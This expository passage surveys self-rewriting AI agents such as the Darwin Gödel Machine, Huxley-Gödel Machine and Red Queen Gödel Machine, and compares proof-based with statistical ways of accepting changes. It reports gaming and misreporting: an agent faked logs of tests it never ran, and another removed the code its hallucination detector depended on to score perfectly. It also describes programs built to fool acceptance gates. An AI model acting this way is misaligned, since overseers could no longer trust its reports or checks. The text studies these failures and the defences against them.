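AI agents that rewrite their own code usually need only good test results to approve a change, whereas Amin's programming language accepts a change to its interpreter only with a proof that Lean has checked. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known self-rewriting agent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

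The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a Python program and a language model. The program can change, but the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed. At first the agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them completely. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
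2. A language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it does well enough.

The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. On one benchmark, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents.

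After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes also helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the system had not used during the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%.

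Zhang, Hu and colleagues dropped the original Gödel machine's proof requirement because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. They give the example of a testing tool that helps an agent in one setting but confuses it in another. It is reasonable not to demand a proof of benefit, since nobody has axioms that describe how a language model will react to a new tool, but some other properties of the tool can be proved.

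Without proofs, the result depends heavily on the tests. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) re-analysed the system's public logs. In 145 cases where the system had shown a failed task to the model proposing the change, the new agent solved that task 12 times. The expected number was about 16 if the choice of task made no difference. A typical change in the main SWE-bench run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

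He then simulated the run with changes that had no effect on average. Selection by test scores still raised the best score to a median of 51%, close to the 50% in the real run. This shows that selection alone could explain the gain, but the simulation used measurements from the same run, so it doesn't prove that the real changes had no average effect.

### A perfect score without doing the task

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes how an agent sometimes wrote a fake log of tests it had never run. The agent later read the log and concluded that its code had passed.

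The developers tried to get the system to fix this. The agent's program already added special markers to its log whenever the agent really used a tool. When the language model invented a tool's output, it tended to copy the markers too, so a detection function searched the model's own text for them. An agent could score up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks, for using tools without inventing results.

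One agent scored 1.67 with changes that partly solved the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the detection function could not detect them without the markers.

The developers had hidden the detection function from the agent, and they found that this kind of cheating happened more often when the function was visible. Hiding it wasn't enough, because the function relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. Requiring a proof about the score would not have helped either, because the agent really did score 2.0. The developers caught the problem because the archive records every change and they could read the code.

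### How later systems accept changes

Later developers have mostly changed how their systems choose which agents to modify, or what grades the results.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. The measures that two earlier systems used had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with descendants' performance. The paper's system pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, which raised the correlation to 0.63 on one benchmark and 0.78 on the other. It scored 56.7% on SWE-bench tasks with less than half the computing time.

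The paper, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, includes a theorem that a system with exact knowledge of how well each agent's descendants would turn out could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that the system can repeat tests under the same conditions and that finding proofs uses no resources. The real system only estimates how well descendants will turn out from test results, so it does not have the Gödel machine's guarantee.

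*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the agent more evidence before it makes a change, such as its results on several tasks or another agent's attempt at the same task. The system raised a fairly small model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%, but it still relies on the benchmark's tests to judge the result.

In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, but the evaluation stays fixed. On the task of predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the median score over five runs rose from 0% to 71% (95% confidence interval 59% to 75%). The first agent scored 0% because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

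*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose evaluator can also change. For programming, the evaluator includes an AI code reviewer. At certain points, the system tests the current reviewer and possible replacements on a fixed set of patches that people have already accepted or rejected. A replacement takes over only if it does better, and the system then deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer. The agents can't change the labelled patches, which keeps the reviewers' standards from drifting towards whatever the coders produce. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the resulting coder solved 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% for a system with a fixed evaluator.

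Other systems use faster or better-protected signals. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) uses an AI judge to compare pairs of agents before their tests have finished. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), a system called AIDE² keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

| System | Basis for keeping or building on a change | What has to be right |
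|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The child still works, and its test score affects how often it becomes a parent | The benchmark's tasks and tests |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Pooled test scores of an agent and its descendants | The tests, and the link between past and future descendants |
| Hyperagents | Scores from a fixed evaluation | The tests and the human decisions used as correct answers |
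| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Tests and a replaceable AI evaluator | The labelled examples used to choose the evaluator |
| Fast Tree-search | An AI judge's comparisons, then tests | The judge and the tests |

### Attempts to keep the proof

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber kept working on the Gödel machine after the original paper. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites their 2012 work but says a feasible implementation "remained elusive" until powerful language-model agents arrived. The agents the paper describes replace the proof with tests, so they make self-modification practical without implementing the original rule.

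*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to combining self-modification with a proof checker. Its agent writes Lean proofs and can rewrite its own tools, prompts and methods. A fixed program outside the agent's control rechecks every finished proof with Lean, rejects proofs containing `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), and ignores the agent's reports of success. The program also runs the agent's code in separate processes and reverts or rejects any change the agent makes to the files that control the checking.

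After 15 generations, the agent solved 45.1% of 244 new problems, up from 12.7%. When the researchers kept the practice problems fixed instead of making them harder over time, the best agent solved 32.0%.

Lean checks the agent's mathematics, not the changes to the agent. A changed agent only has to pass a basic test that it runs, and its score then depends on how many of its proofs Lean accepts. The researchers selected one agent from generation 9 for its results on the practice problems, but it solved only 11.9% of the new problems, fewer than the original agent. Every proof Lean accepted from it could still be valid, because the proofs establish mathematical theorems and not that the agent has become better at finding proofs.

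Amin's language can require a proof of the change itself because its requirement, that existing programs still work, has an exact definition.

### What a statistical test can promise

Suppose an agent proposes 100 useless changes, and the system tests each with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting it. On average, the system accepts five of them. If the tests are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

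$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 99.4\%$$

If the agent also proposes 10 useful changes and the test detects 8 of them, the system accepts 13 changes. Five of those, or about 38%, are useless, even though the test accepts only 5% of useless changes.

Many systems accept any change that raises the score. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested this rule on three benchmarks with two language models. On average, about 46% of the accepted changes were no better than the version they replaced. Some had scored higher only by chance on the sampled tasks. Reusing the same tasks makes the problem worse, because the agent learns from earlier results and its later changes can fit those tasks.

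Their own method reduced the figure to 2.8%. The system starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each task, multiplies it by a number that is usually above 1 if the new version did better and below 1 if it did worse. The designer chooses these numbers so that a bad change cannot raise the score on average. If the system accepts a change only when the score reaches 100, a bad change has at most a 1% chance of ever being accepted, even if the system checks the score after every task.

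The method also has a budget for errors over the whole run. A language model helps decide how much of it to allocate to each proposal, but can never allocate more than remains. Poor choices could therefore cause the system to miss useful changes, but would not break the guarantee. The guarantee does depend on an assumption about how much reusing tasks can inflate a score, and the developers have to choose that number.

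Wu and colleagues set a stricter goal in their work on statistical Gödel machines. They limit the chance of accepting even one useless change over the whole run. One way to do this is to give test number k an error rate of

$$\alpha_k=\frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

Test k has an error rate of 5%/(k(k+1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and about 0.045% for the tenth. Because 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the total never exceeds 5%, however many tests there are. But later tests are more likely to miss useful changes. In one calculation, a test with a 5% error rate detected a certain useful change 28.7% of the time, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth test's error rate.

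One experiment tested the method on a program that calculates integrals, in 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. With only a quick check on eight examples, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was no improvement. With the full method, none did, but it needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate for each change also made no mistakes, and it needed slightly fewer comparisons than the full method. The full method therefore gave a stronger guarantee than the ordinary test but no visible benefit over it in this experiment.

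They also used the method while training an image classifier. The first change raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points and passed the test. The second seemed to add 0.43 points during development, but the gain disappeared in 25,000 new comparisons, so the system kept the earlier version.

### Test errors and proof errors

A statistical test measures how well a change works on average, for inputs like those in the sample. Suppose the owner of the spending agent tests its new payment routine on 25,000 random lists of requests and it never exceeds the cap. At 95% confidence, the routine could still fail on about one list in 8,300. A hostile supplier might look for such a list, whereas the proof by induction shows that the routine stays within the cap on every list.

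Each new statistical test is another chance to accept a bad change by luck, so the error budget has to cover every attempt. A correct proof checker with a sound logic never accepts a proof of a false theorem, no matter how many attempts are made. But an agent that finds a bug in the checker can exploit it every time, so an error rate can't describe that risk.

Average scores are particularly poor at revealing rare disasters. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses. An agent that saves a little money on almost every purchase but loses everything on one in 100,000 would probably score well in a test of a few thousand purchases.

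### Which changes a proof can cover

In one change from the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, an agent replaced the tool that overwrote whole files with one that replaces a single piece of text. The new tool is supposed to make the replacement only if the old text appears exactly once in the file, and otherwise leave the file alone. The agent wrote five tests for it.

Someone could state this requirement exactly and prove that the tool meets it for every file and every piece of text, given a correct description of Python and the file system. Many later agents built on this tool, so it seems to have been useful. But no one could have proved in advance that it would help, because that depended on how a language model would use it.

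| Change | What a proof could establish | What still needs testing or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A faster version of a routine | It gives the same results as the old version | Whether the speed matters in practice |
| A new file-editing tool | It changes only the requested text | Whether the agent works better with it |
| New code for reading messages | It never accesses memory it shouldn't | Whether it understands the messages correctly |
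| A new search procedure | It stops within a fixed number of steps | Whether it finds better answers |
| New instructions for a language model | Very little beyond limits enforced by other code | Almost all of the intended effect |
| New weights for a neural network | Some properties of its output for a defined range of inputs | Whether it answers well in general |

The last row is the hardest. Many neural networks are built from units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any given combination of units passing on their input, the network's output is a linear formula. But a network with only 300 such units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Verification programs can rule out large groups of combinations at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units, and large language models have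 billions of weights.

Even a much faster verifier would need a theorem to prove. For an image classifier, a typical theorem is that changing each pixel of a particular picture by a tiny amount won't change the label. That is useful against some kinds of tampering, but it doesn't establish that the label is right, because there is no formal definition of what a dog looks like. There is no formal definition of a helpful answer to a question either.

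A provable statement about accuracy may cover only the images tested. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and tested it on 12,804 images that they had set aside. The accepted change raised accuracy on those images from 65.36% to 77.35%. A program could in principle prove this as a theorem about those images, because the calculation is finite. To expect similar results on other images, the developers would still need a sample and an assumption about where future images come from.

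### Useful changes without a proof

Requiring a proof that every change is beneficial would block most of the changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, including the good ones. Better proof search would help only partly. Moser and colleagues describe a program that computes whether the gate will accept it, then does its task badly if it will be accepted and well if it will be rejected. Any gate that always reaches a decision is wrong about this program. They also show that making the gate's decisions partly random does not avoid the problem.

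An ordinary agent is unlikely to write such a program by accident, but one with a copy of the gate could use it to predict the gate's decision. A fixed time limit makes reliable decisions possible again, but Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise the score within that limit while lowering the true score. For example, if the owner of the spending agent measures savings over one week, each change could save 1 more that week and cost 10 later.

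In the Darwin Gödel Machine, no person approves each change. The developers choose the benchmark beforehand, run the agents in a sandbox, and can examine the record of changes afterwards. This is reasonable for an experiment, where a bad new version of the agent only takes up archive space and wastes computing time. An agent that spends real money needs stricter rules for approving changes, and these rules can vary with the kind of change.

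Suppose the agent writes a new program for choosing suppliers. It can't prove that the program will save money, but it doesn't need to change the payment routine, which already has a proof, so the cap holds however bad the program's choices are. The owner can use a statistical test to decide whether the choices are better. If the agent wants to change the test or the way it measures savings, the owner should decide that separately. Wu and colleagues likewise keep the evaluator and the error budget out of the agent's reach, and say that passing the old test does not authorise a change to the test.

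Collecting the evidence may take a long time. Suppose the owner scores each purchase from 0 to 1 and the new program is better by 0.05 on average. A simple test from Wu and colleagues, with a 5% error rate, guarantees at least an 80% chance of detecting this gain after about 7,200 comparisons. An agent that makes 20 purchases a week would take almost seven years to reach that number. A gain of 0.01 would need about 180,000 comparisons. Other tests can need fewer.

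The owner will therefore often have to decide before the statistics are clear. The owner could let the new program choose suppliers for a tenth of the budget, with its own proved cap of 10. This limits the possible loss while the owner collects more evidence, and the owner can switch back to the old program if the results are poor.
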